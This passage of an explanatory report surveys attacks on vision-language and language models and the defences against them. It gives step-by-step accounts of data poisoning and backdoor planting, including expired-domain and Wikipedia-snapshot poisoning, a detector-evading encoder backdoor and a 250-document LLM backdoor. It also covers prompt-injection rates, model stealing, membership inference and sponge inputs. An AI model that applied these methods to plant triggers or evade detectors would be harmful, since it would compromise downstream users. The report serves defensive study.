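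Later models did far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, gives an attack success rate of 0.43 percent for a single attempt on Claude Mythos Preview in computer use. Its figure for Opus 4.6, 17.8 percent, matches the one VentureBeat gives for a model without safeguards, so the Mythos figure was probably also measured without safeguards. The summary isn't fully consistent about another benchmark.

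The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The article describes this as a result in Anthropic's own software, so it isn't a test of the model alone. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. Real attackers will also try things the test didn't include.

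OpenAI and Google published less that is relevant to attacks through screens. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports injection tests only for known attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models. Customers can't compare models without these figures, though a missing figure doesn't mean that a model is weak.

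### Would a real attacker bother?

Most of the results in this section come from simulations, stored photographs or test websites. The physical trials involved a turtle, a baseball, some household objects, road signs and a small robot car. The researchers set up every target themselves, so none of these trials is a confirmed attack on someone else's system. People outside research have planted written instructions for AI models, as in the court filing and the CVs described earlier, but those were text files.

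One objection to this research is that real attackers have easier options. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down without knowing anything about the cars' software. On a web page, a written instruction is easier to make than a computed picture, and in tests by Wu and colleagues it also worked more often on GPT-4o, 40 percent of the time compared with 10 to 31 percent.

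The researchers' replies mostly concern who notices the attack and who does the work of preparing it. A missing stop sign also affects human drivers, who may report it, whereas a few stickers can pass for graffiti. Brown and colleagues point out that one person can compute a patch and share it online for others to print. They add that many systems run without anyone checking the inputs, so the patch needn't be subtle. Wu and colleagues argue that altered pictures on web pages are harder to spot than planted text and easier to pass off as innocent.

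Aichberger and colleagues also argue that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a picture that succeeded once in a million cases would still compromise hundreds of computers. But their picture failed on a model it wasn't made for, so the number of computers at risk depends on how many people use an agent built on one of the targeted models.

For road signs, the objection seems strong against computed stickers, because Eykholt and colleagues needed the classifier's weights and left open whether the attack would work without them. The objection is much weaker against written signs, which are themselves a simple method. In tests by Burbano and colleagues, well-chosen words in black and white worked on GPT-4o 66 percent of the time in a driving task and 87 percent of the time in the car-tracking task.

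On computer screens, whether an attack works depends on the agent. Planted text is an attacker's obvious first choice, but text filters are improving, and they don't catch adversarial images. These images are most useful against an agent built on an open model, or one with an open component such as the captioner in Wu's tests.

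## Can a model be corrupted through its training data or its files?

The attacks described so far change only a model's input, but an attacker can also corrupt the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. An attacker can also edit a finished model's weights and offer the altered file to others. Either method can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

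### A yellow square on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it does well on the customer's own test pictures. A dishonest trainer can pass this test as follows:

1. Copy some of the training pictures and stamp a trigger on each copy.
2. Give the copies the label the attacker wants.
3. Train the network on the original pictures and the stamped copies together.

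The customer's test pictures don't contain the trigger, so the network handles them normally. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in one corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. Each time, more than 99.9 percent of the digits with the trigger got the false label, while the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

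They then trained a sign detector on 8,612 pictures of American roads, using triggers about the size of a sticky note.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The yellow square lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points, which a customer would hardly notice. The bomb was riskier for the attacker because it lowered accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, and a customer who tested each type of sign separately might have become suspicious.

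Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Eykholt and colleagues had to compute their stickers to exploit weaknesses the classifier already had, but a dishonest trainer can choose almost any everyday object as the trigger.

### Captions from the open web

In the digit experiments, the attack worked when stamped pictures made up 10 percent of the training data, which is more than an outsider could usually supply. CLIP, however, learns from picture-caption pairs that nobody reviews by hand, and far fewer bad pairs can corrupt it.

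In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained an open version of CLIP on 3 million captioned pictures from the web. In their simplest attack, they picked one picture and a false label, such as "basketball", and added several copies of the picture to the training data, each with a different caption that mentioned basketball.

The captions have to vary because training can bring a picture and a caption together by moving either one's vector. If all the copies had the same caption, training could move that caption's vector and leave the picture's where it was. With many different captions, moving the picture's vector is easier. To plant a backdoor, the attacker instead stamps a small pattern on many different pictures and gives them all captions for the target label.

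Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million were enough to make the model assign the chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, to the chosen picture 40 percent of the time. A backdoor needed 300 poisoned pairs to succeed 50 percent of the time, with a trigger that covered about half a percent of the picture. Two unrelated pictures normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in this model, but adding the trigger to both raised it to 0.78.

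Carlini and Terzis also kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 while varying the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor held steady until the dataset reached a million pairs, then weakened. Above some minimum number of poisoned pairs, adding clean data apparently did little to weaken the backdoor.

### Getting into the dataset

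Data poisoning is a practical threat only if the attacker can get bad examples into a dataset that people use. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to do this.

Many picture datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures separately. When the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of the roughly 400 million picture-caption pairs in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

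The attacker can't change the captions, but can look for addresses whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 pictures, the trained model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60 percent of the time. They also bought several expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned pictures. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads they could have poisoned.

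An attacker can also corrupt training data through Wikipedia, a common source of text for language models. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia publishes full copies of its text on a fixed schedule, saving the articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is saved, the false text stays in the published copy even if a volunteer later removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that this could work for 6.5 percent of English articles, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale.

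A 2022 search for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two of the datasets found none, but it covered only this method.

### Poisoned pairs that look correct

A person who checked the image-caption pairs in these CLIP attacks could see that the captions were wrong. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed this giveaway in an attack on visual instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a VLM on example conversations about pictures.

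Suppose the attacker wants the VLM to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. They use the pull-towards objective from attacks on finished VLMs to alter a photograph of Biden, by at most 8/255 per colour value, until the vision encoder's output for it is close to its output for a photograph of Trump. The altered photograph still looks like Biden, and its caption correctly says so. But the language model receives vectors like those for Trump together with text about Biden, and learns to connect the two. After that, the VLM mistakes ordinary photographs of Trump for Biden, without the attacker having to be present or add a trigger.

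Xu and colleagues added 50 such pairs to 3,500 clean ones and tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture. The tuned model then identified Trump as Biden in over 95 percent of new photographs, and mistook a car's engine warning light for its low-fuel light in over 80 percent. Its scores on two general benchmarks barely changed. The method could also make the model describe junk food as nutritious. A similar test, which tried to make the model call video games good for physical health, is weaker evidence because a model tuned only on clean pairs already did so for about half the pictures.

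Pictures prepared on two other VLMs also worked on LLaVA-1.5, though less well. The tuning set was small, so these results don't show whether 50 pairs would be enough among hundreds of thousands.

### One encoder in many products

An attacker can also tamper with the encoder's weights directly. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models*, describe an attack called BadVision. The attacker downloads a clean encoder and a collection of ordinary pictures, then proceeds in two stages:

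1. Compute one faint noise pattern that moves the encoder's output for any picture towards its output for a target picture. This pattern is the trigger.
2. Retrain the encoder until the trigger moves the output almost all the way, while ordinary pictures still give nearly the same output as before.

The trigger already works to some extent before retraining, so the weights need only small changes. Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99 percent.

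Liu and Zhang's results also suggest that poisoned captions are a weaker threat to VLMs than to CLIP used as a classifier. They measured how similar the encoder's outputs were for pictures with a trigger and for a target picture. On one CLIP encoder, Carlini and Terzis's attack raised the average similarity only from 0.232 to 0.265. Captions contain little information about a scene's colours or background, so Liu and Zhang argue that poisoned captions can tie a trigger to a label but can't control such details. However, an attacker who only wants the VLM to name the wrong object may not need to control them.

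Training a good encoder is expensive, so VLM developers reuse published ones, and a tampered encoder can spread widely as a result. The developers of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 froze the encoder while they trained the rest of the model, so any backdoor in it would have passed unchanged into the finished VLM and into any product built on it. The attacker doesn't need to know which products use the encoder, since the same trigger works on all of them. A backdoor planted by tuning the language model is harder to spread. Liu and Zhang say that such backdoors don't carry over even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA.

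The attacker still has to persuade developers to use the doctored file. A team that downloads CLIP from OpenAI is not at risk from a doctored copy on someone else's page.

### 250 documents in a language model

Researchers long described the poisoning of language models as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. An earlier study assumed the attacker controlled 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

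Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt a model. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

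Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure this, they used perplexity, which for a text of *m* tokens is

exp( −(1/*m*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely tokens. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

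Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution by clean text. The attacker may also benefit because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so ordinary training does little to correct the model's response to it.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

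The 250-document result is limited to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but doesn't steal data or help anyone commit a crime. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the safety training that commercial models receive, or whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in one particular situation, needs more documents. They also didn't test models above 13 billion parameters.

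### Checking where data and models come from

Japan's 総務省 relies mainly on checking that data and models are trustworthy, but doesn't explain how to do so.

For pictures, Carlini and colleagues propose that the dataset's maintainer publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers then discard any download whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack through expired domains, but it also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash. A more tolerant hash would keep these pictures, but attackers can design a picture to match it.

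Maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Three datasets that came out later still had none.

One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors. This would catch 90 percent of bad edits, compared with 50 percent for a five-minute wait.

A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed. If a picture was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it, its hash will still match. Similarly, a hash can expose an altered copy of an encoder, but it can't show whether the publisher trained the original honestly.

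### Filtering mismatched pairs

A developer can use a model like CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture, and drop the pairs with low scores. This should catch crude poison, such as a photograph of a cat with a caption about basketball. The developer has to run this check on the downloaded pictures, because an attacker who buys an expired domain can swap the pictures after the dataset's maintainer has checked them.

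The filter is itself a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it with an adversarial example. Carlini and Terzis raise this objection to filters that remove near-duplicate pictures, and say that a little random noise is enough to get past filters that look for exact copies.

The pairs in *Shadowcast* are harder to filter because, to a person, each picture matches its caption. A filter built on the encoder that the attacker targeted might still flag them, because that encoder represents the picture of Biden as similar to one of Trump. Xu and colleagues did not test this or any other dedicated defence. They found that the attack still worked in three of four tasks when they compressed the training pictures as JPEGs, which often removes faint noise.

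Filtering text has a similar gap. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a language model a secret response without including it in the training data, so a filter that searches for the harmful response would find nothing.

Defenders do have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poison first. The developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model with methods the attacker didn't foresee.

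### Searching for the trigger

To check a classifier for a backdoor, a defender can take each label in turn and search for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give every picture that label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the backdoor's target. A vision encoder has no labels, so this search doesn't work on it.

A method called DECREE instead searches for noise that makes the encoder's outputs for different pictures nearly identical. This takes strong noise in a clean encoder, but faint noise is often enough in one with a backdoor. Liu and Zhang designed BadVision to evade DECREE. During the retraining, they also made the encoder insensitive to noise patterns other than the trigger, so DECREE's search gives much the same result as it would on a clean encoder. They report that the leading detectors could not detect the attack effectively, but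 they were testing their own attack, and newer detectors may do better. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), for example, is a later attempt to detect backdoors in whole vision-language models.

Some backdoors are triggered by something already present in ordinary pictures rather than by a stamped pattern. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes such an attack, in which the attacker controls the training. If the trigger were a dog, any photograph with a dog in it would set off the backdoor, and a search for suspicious patches would miss it.

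### Retraining on clean data

Further training on clean data may not erase a backdoor, because clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the network's response to it. Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor that made it misread American signs at random, and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. Before the retraining, they also made versions with a stronger backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons.

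| Network after retraining | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoor | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoor, weights × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoor, weights × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The basic backdoor survived retraining in weakened form, and the backdoored network did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary signs. The retraining didn't change the convolutional layers, which contained the neurons that detect the trigger. VLM developers who freeze the encoder likewise leave any backdoor in it unchanged.

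Retraining the whole network may work better. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German, then continued training the whole model on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Earlier results on language models are inconclusive. One team found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of later training. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though that team had not planted them during the initial training.

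Retraining also requires data the developer knows is clean. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a repair for poisoned CLIP models, poisoned 1,500 pairs in a public dataset of about 3 million for its tests. It had to assume that the rest of its copy, downloaded in January 2022, was clean.

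## Can an attacker copy a model, expose its training data or run up its costs?

Poisoning has to happen before a model goes into use, but an attacker who can only send queries to a deployed model may be able to copy it, learn about its training data or make it expensive to run. Slides that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) published in October 2025 list four studies in which researchers copied VLMs or probed their training data.

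### Copying a classifier from its labels

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, copied classifiers without using any of the original training data. They sent the target 3.4 million pictures from two public collections, stored each picture with the label that came back, and trained a second network on these pairs. Many of the labels made no sense. A facial-expression classifier has to call a photograph of a boat "happy", "sad" or one of five other expressions. But each answer reveals a little about where the classifier draws its boundaries, and from millions of them the second network learns to draw similar ones. (An attacker can then use the copy as a surrogate for preparing altered images.)

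The table gives accuracy on new pictures. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained on a much smaller set of relevant pictures with correct labels.

| Task | Target | Copy, general pictures | Copy, some relevant pictures added | Small set, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.0% | 87.4% | 82.5% |
| Objects | 95.3% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Crosswalks in satellite pictures | 95.8% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 92.8% |

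These tests were fairly easy for the attacker because the copy had the same architecture as the target and no task had more than nine classes. The general pictures also included many cats, cars and ships, which the object classifier was built to recognise.

Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, with four days of queries that cost $342. The copy reached 97.3 percent of the service's accuracy, but the service itself classified only 35.1 percent of the test faces correctly. A model trained on the small, correctly labelled set reached 82.5 percent on the same test, so the copy had little value.

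Rounding the confidence scores, one of the ministry's measures against copying, has no effect on this attack, which uses only labels. Rate limits do slow it down, and 三井物産セキュアディレクション suggests limiting the queries from each internet address. The attack on Microsoft's service sent about ten pictures per second, so a limit of one per second would lengthen it from 4 days to 40. However, an attacker with 40 addresses could finish in one day.

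Two of the four studies in the October slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) copied VLMs in much the same way. In one, the attacker sends pictures or captions to a model that matches pictures with captions, records the best match for each and trains on the pairs. The other copies a medical VLM. Medical pictures are hard to obtain, so the attacker alters ordinary photographs until they lead to the kind of text found in medical reports. The slides give no success rates for either attack.

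### Recovering one layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered actual weights from commercial LLMs instead of training an imitation. They targeted the last layer, a grid of numbers *W* that turns the model's internal vector *g* into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = *W* · *g*

The vector has *h* numbers, and the vocabulary has many more tokens, so the scores can't vary freely. Suppose *h* is 2 and there are five tokens. Every list of five scores is then a weighted sum of the same two columns of *W*. Once the attacker has seen two independent lists, any third list is a weighted sum of those two. In a real attack, they collect lists for random prompts until each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is *h*, which is a clue to the model's size. The attacker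 can also recover *W* from the lists, but only multiplied by an unknown *h* by *h* matrix.

Commercial services don't return full lists of scores. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. Together, these features let an attacker recover the full list. Suppose the most likely token scores 12 and the token the attacker wants to measure scores 3. Adding a bias of 20 raises the second token's score to 23, which puts it in the top five with a log-probability 11 above the first token's. Subtracting the bias from 11 gives −9, the true difference between the two scores. One query can measure four tokens this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per list.

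Recovering the layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's small model ada and $12 for babbage. OpenAI confirmed the sizes the attack found, 1,024 and 2,048. For GPT-3.5, Carlini and colleagues measured only *h*, at a cost of $200 to $800 depending on the version, and withheld its value at OpenAI's request. They see no obvious way to reach deeper layers and no immediate practical use for this one, so the attack falls far short of copying a whole model. A VLM that writes through a language model has the same kind of last layer and would be vulnerable to the same attack if its interface offered the same features.

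OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications advises providers to leave token probabilities out of replies, or to round them or add noise if customers need them, for example to spot signs of made-up answers. Withholding probabilities means the attack needs more queries, but doesn't stop it. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then work out the missing score from the bias required. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, or about 15 times as many.

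Every version of the attack needs the bias setting, so removing it would stop them all. But some customers use the setting to control what the model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would keep part of that function and still block the attack.

### Training on a competitor's answers

A company can copy a rival model's abilities without its exact weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the largest American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs. Distillation is the Copycat method with written answers in place of labels, and a written answer contains far more to learn from than a label.

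Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged targets were mostly reasoning, coding and tool use, but Moonshot's also included computer vision.

Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a later report with higher figures, in which Anthropic names seven companies and attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and trained its Qwen models on the result. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, so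 a limit strict enough to stop it might also restrict busy programmers.

These figures come from the accusers. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes the same charge against six companies, five of them also on Anthropic's list. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published logs or training data that would prove the campaigns, and that Moonshot has denied developing its models by distillation. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports. The number of exchanges measures the attackers' effort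 but doesn't show how much their models gained.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim of 12 October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text that distillers extract by 90 to 99 percent. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests trigger the safeguards by mistake. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the measures include preventing new accounts from editing Claude's earlier turns in a conversation, setting tighter limits for persistent offenders and charging for some blocked requests.

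The claimed reduction covers reasoning text on Anthropic's own platform. Ordinary answers are also useful for training, and a company can't withhold those from paying customers. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic has not yet seen a sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new safeguards, and that distillers spread their traffic over several providers. IBTimes UK cites an anonymously sourced report that DeepSeek and Moonshot have already turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

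### Was this picture in the training data?

Attackers use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can do harm even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's scan was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, exploited the fact that classifiers often behave differently on data they were trained on. The attack goes as follows:

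1. Train several "shadow" models that imitate the target, on data of the attacker's own.
2. Query each shadow model with records from its training set and records from outside it, and save the scores.
3. Train another model to tell the two kinds of scores apart.
4. Give that model the target's scores for the record in question.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that a much simpler rule, counting a record as a member if the target's confidence is above a threshold, does almost as well. For example, if a classifier gives its label a confidence of 0.998 for a training picture and 0.951 for a new one, a threshold of 0.98 separates them. If the provider rounds the scores to one decimal, both become 1.0 and no threshold can separate them.

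In tests by Shokri and colleagues, rounding helped much less than this example suggests. The table shows how often the attack was right about two sets of records, each with 100 classes, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Regularisation here penalises large weights during training, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

| Defence | Shopping records | Hospital stays |
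|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 83% |
| Scores rounded to three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Label only, no scores | 66% | 73% |
| Moderate regularisation | 77% | 66% |
| Strongest regularisation tested | 53% | 52% |

Rounding confidence scores hides the difference between training records and new ones only when the target model gives both very high confidence. If a new record scores 0.6 and a training record 0.99, an attacker can still tell them apart after rounding to one decimal.

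The attack works even without scores because a classifier makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data. Suppose a classifier labels every training record correctly but only 66 percent of new ones. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the label is correct will be right about all the members and 34 percent of the non-members, or 67 percent of an even mixture. The attacker needs to know the true label, but one who holds the record often knows it.

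With pictures, an attacker can also roughly estimate a model's confidence from labels alone. They send 100 copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and count how often the label stays the same. If it stays the same for 97 copies of one picture and 71 of another, the first is more likely to be a training picture. This takes 100 queries per picture instead of one, so a rate limit hinders it more than rounding confidence scores does.

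Regularisation was the most effective defence in the table, and at moderate strength it even raised the shopping model's accuracy from 66 to 72 percent. The strongest setting cut the hospital model's accuracy from 55 to 35 percent. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. For any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models, it requires that

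*P*(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · *P*(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*)

Here ε is a privacy setting, not a limit on pixel changes. If ε is 0.1, one record can make any outcome at most about 10.5 percent more likely, so the finished model reveals very little about that record. This protection again reduces accuracy, and the loss can be considerable when ε is small.

The October slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) also recommend training on adversarial examples to protect against membership inference, but the 2019 paper on privacy risks treats such training as a possible source of leaks. This is plausible because the training fits the model to each training picture and the images close to it, which may make those pictures easier to identify as training data.

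A VLM usually gives no class scores, but it computes a probability for every token. In the attack the slides describe, the attacker has the VLM write about a picture, feeds the picture and the text back in, and uses the token probabilities to calculate how uncertain the model was. Providers of closed models can block this version by withholding the probabilities, but anyone who runs an open model can compute them.

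The slides give no success rate for this attack, and a rate would mean little unless we knew how the researchers chose the pictures. If the members were photographs from 2014 and the non-members were from 2024, an attack could separate them by the phones and cars they show, without detecting membership. Researchers can check for this by trying to separate the two groups without querying the model. If that works, a high success rate is not evidence of a leak. Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting one collection at random before training, but few can afford to train a large VLM, and developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data.

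### Reconstructing pictures and recovering text

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training pictures looked like. Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2015 on small image classifiers. The attacker starts from a random picture *x* and follows the gradient to

maximise *p*(label | *x*)

Model inversion searches for an input in the same way as a targeted adversarial attack, but with no original picture to stay close to. If each label stands for one person, as in face recognition, the result may resemble that person, but for the label "cat" it is at best a typical cat. Shokri and colleagues stress that inversion recovers features of a class, not an actual training picture. With a deep CNN, the search may also produce a pattern that, like adversarial noise, means nothing to a person.

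For VLMs, slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) describe an attack on CLIP that further trains the encoder on adversarial examples, aligns its text and image vectors, and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn the result into a picture. A sharp picture is by itself weak evidence that CLIP stored the details shown, because Stable Diffusion can invent convincing ones.

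The ministry's measures against inversion (rounding scores and restricting access to internal values) can't protect a model with public weights, such as CLIP. A developer who plans to publish a model therefore has to remove sensitive pictures before training. The slides recommend automatic tools for this, with trained reviewers to catch what the tools miss.

Language models can leak their training data more directly, because their output has the same form as that data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) confirmed about 600 memorised passages in text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting more than 30 million different memorised 50-token sequences from GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

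Much of that increase comes from differences in method. The researchers generated far more text, and a program could check every passage because GPT-Neo's training data are public. Sequences can also overlap, so one memorised passage of 1,000 tokens could count as 951 sequences. Even so, the earlier figure was evidently a large underestimate of what an attacker can extract.

A VLM that answers in text can't output a training picture, but it could repeat a memorised caption or a document it was trained to read. 総務省 suggests checking replies for things like names and email addresses before the user sees them. This only catches information with a recognisable form, so it would miss a paragraph from a private letter.

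### Inputs that are expensive to process

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for normal-sized inputs that take an unusual amount of time or energy to process. CNNs leave little room for this because they do almost the same calculation for every picture. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a CNN produces many zeros because it sets negative results to zero after each layer. An attacker can alter a picture to produce fewer zeros. In simulations of such a chip, this raised energy use by only 1 to 3 percent over natural pictures, too little to measure reliably on ordinary graphics processors.

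*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later found simpler pictures that work about as well and take far less computing to make. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) also covers networks that vary their computation from one input to the next, which should let an attacker increase it further.

Language models are much more exposed, because they run again for every token they write and stop only when they produce an end marker. Shumailov and colleagues started with a pool of random strings, then repeatedly kept and recombined the ones that took the most time or energy to process. On a translation model they had full access to, the resulting strings took 26 to 43 times as much time or energy as normal text. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure translator without any knowledge of its internals. An input of 50 characters raised the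 response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters.

With a VLM, an attacker can try to get long answers through the picture. If they have the weights, they can use projected gradient descent to make the end marker less likely at every position *t* of the answer:

minimise Σₜ log *p*(end | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *q*, *x* + δ)

If the VLM writes 1,024 tokens instead of 20, its output is about 51 times as long. The total cost grows by a smaller factor because the picture and the question cost the same as before. Suppose they take up 600 tokens, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. The cost then rises from 600 + 100 = 700 units to 600 + 5,120 = 5,720 units, or about eight times as much.

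Users who pay by the token would only raise their own bill with this attack. It makes more sense against a provider that charges a flat fee, or when an outsider plants the picture where another company's AI agent will read it.

Shumailov and colleagues warn that limiting the rate of queries isn't enough, because an attacker can make each query use more computation. In the example above, a limit of 60 requests a minute normally allows 1,200 output tokens a minute, but under attack it allows 61,440. A limit on tokens per minute prevents this increase.

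Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also recommends capping the length of inputs and outputs. A cap of 200 tokens would hold the attack to ten times the normal output instead of 51, but it would also cut off a user who wants a full page transcribed. Providers can set a different cap for each task. An agent may call the model many times during one task and stay under the cap each time, so it also needs a limit for the whole task.

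## Can a vision-language model be trained or certified to resist altered images?

Developers can make a network more resistant to altered images by training it on such images. This method, called adversarial training, is the first measure that Japan's ministry lists against adversarial examples. It makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. Certification guarantees resistance, but only to very small changes when the images are large, and it suits models that choose from fixed labels better than models that generate free text.

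### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst change to each picture that the budget allows:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(*F*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Training goes as follows:

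1. Take a batch of pictures with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD against the current weights to find a harmful change to each picture.
3. Adjust the weights so that the altered pictures get their correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new changes each time, because the old ones may no longer fool the updated network.

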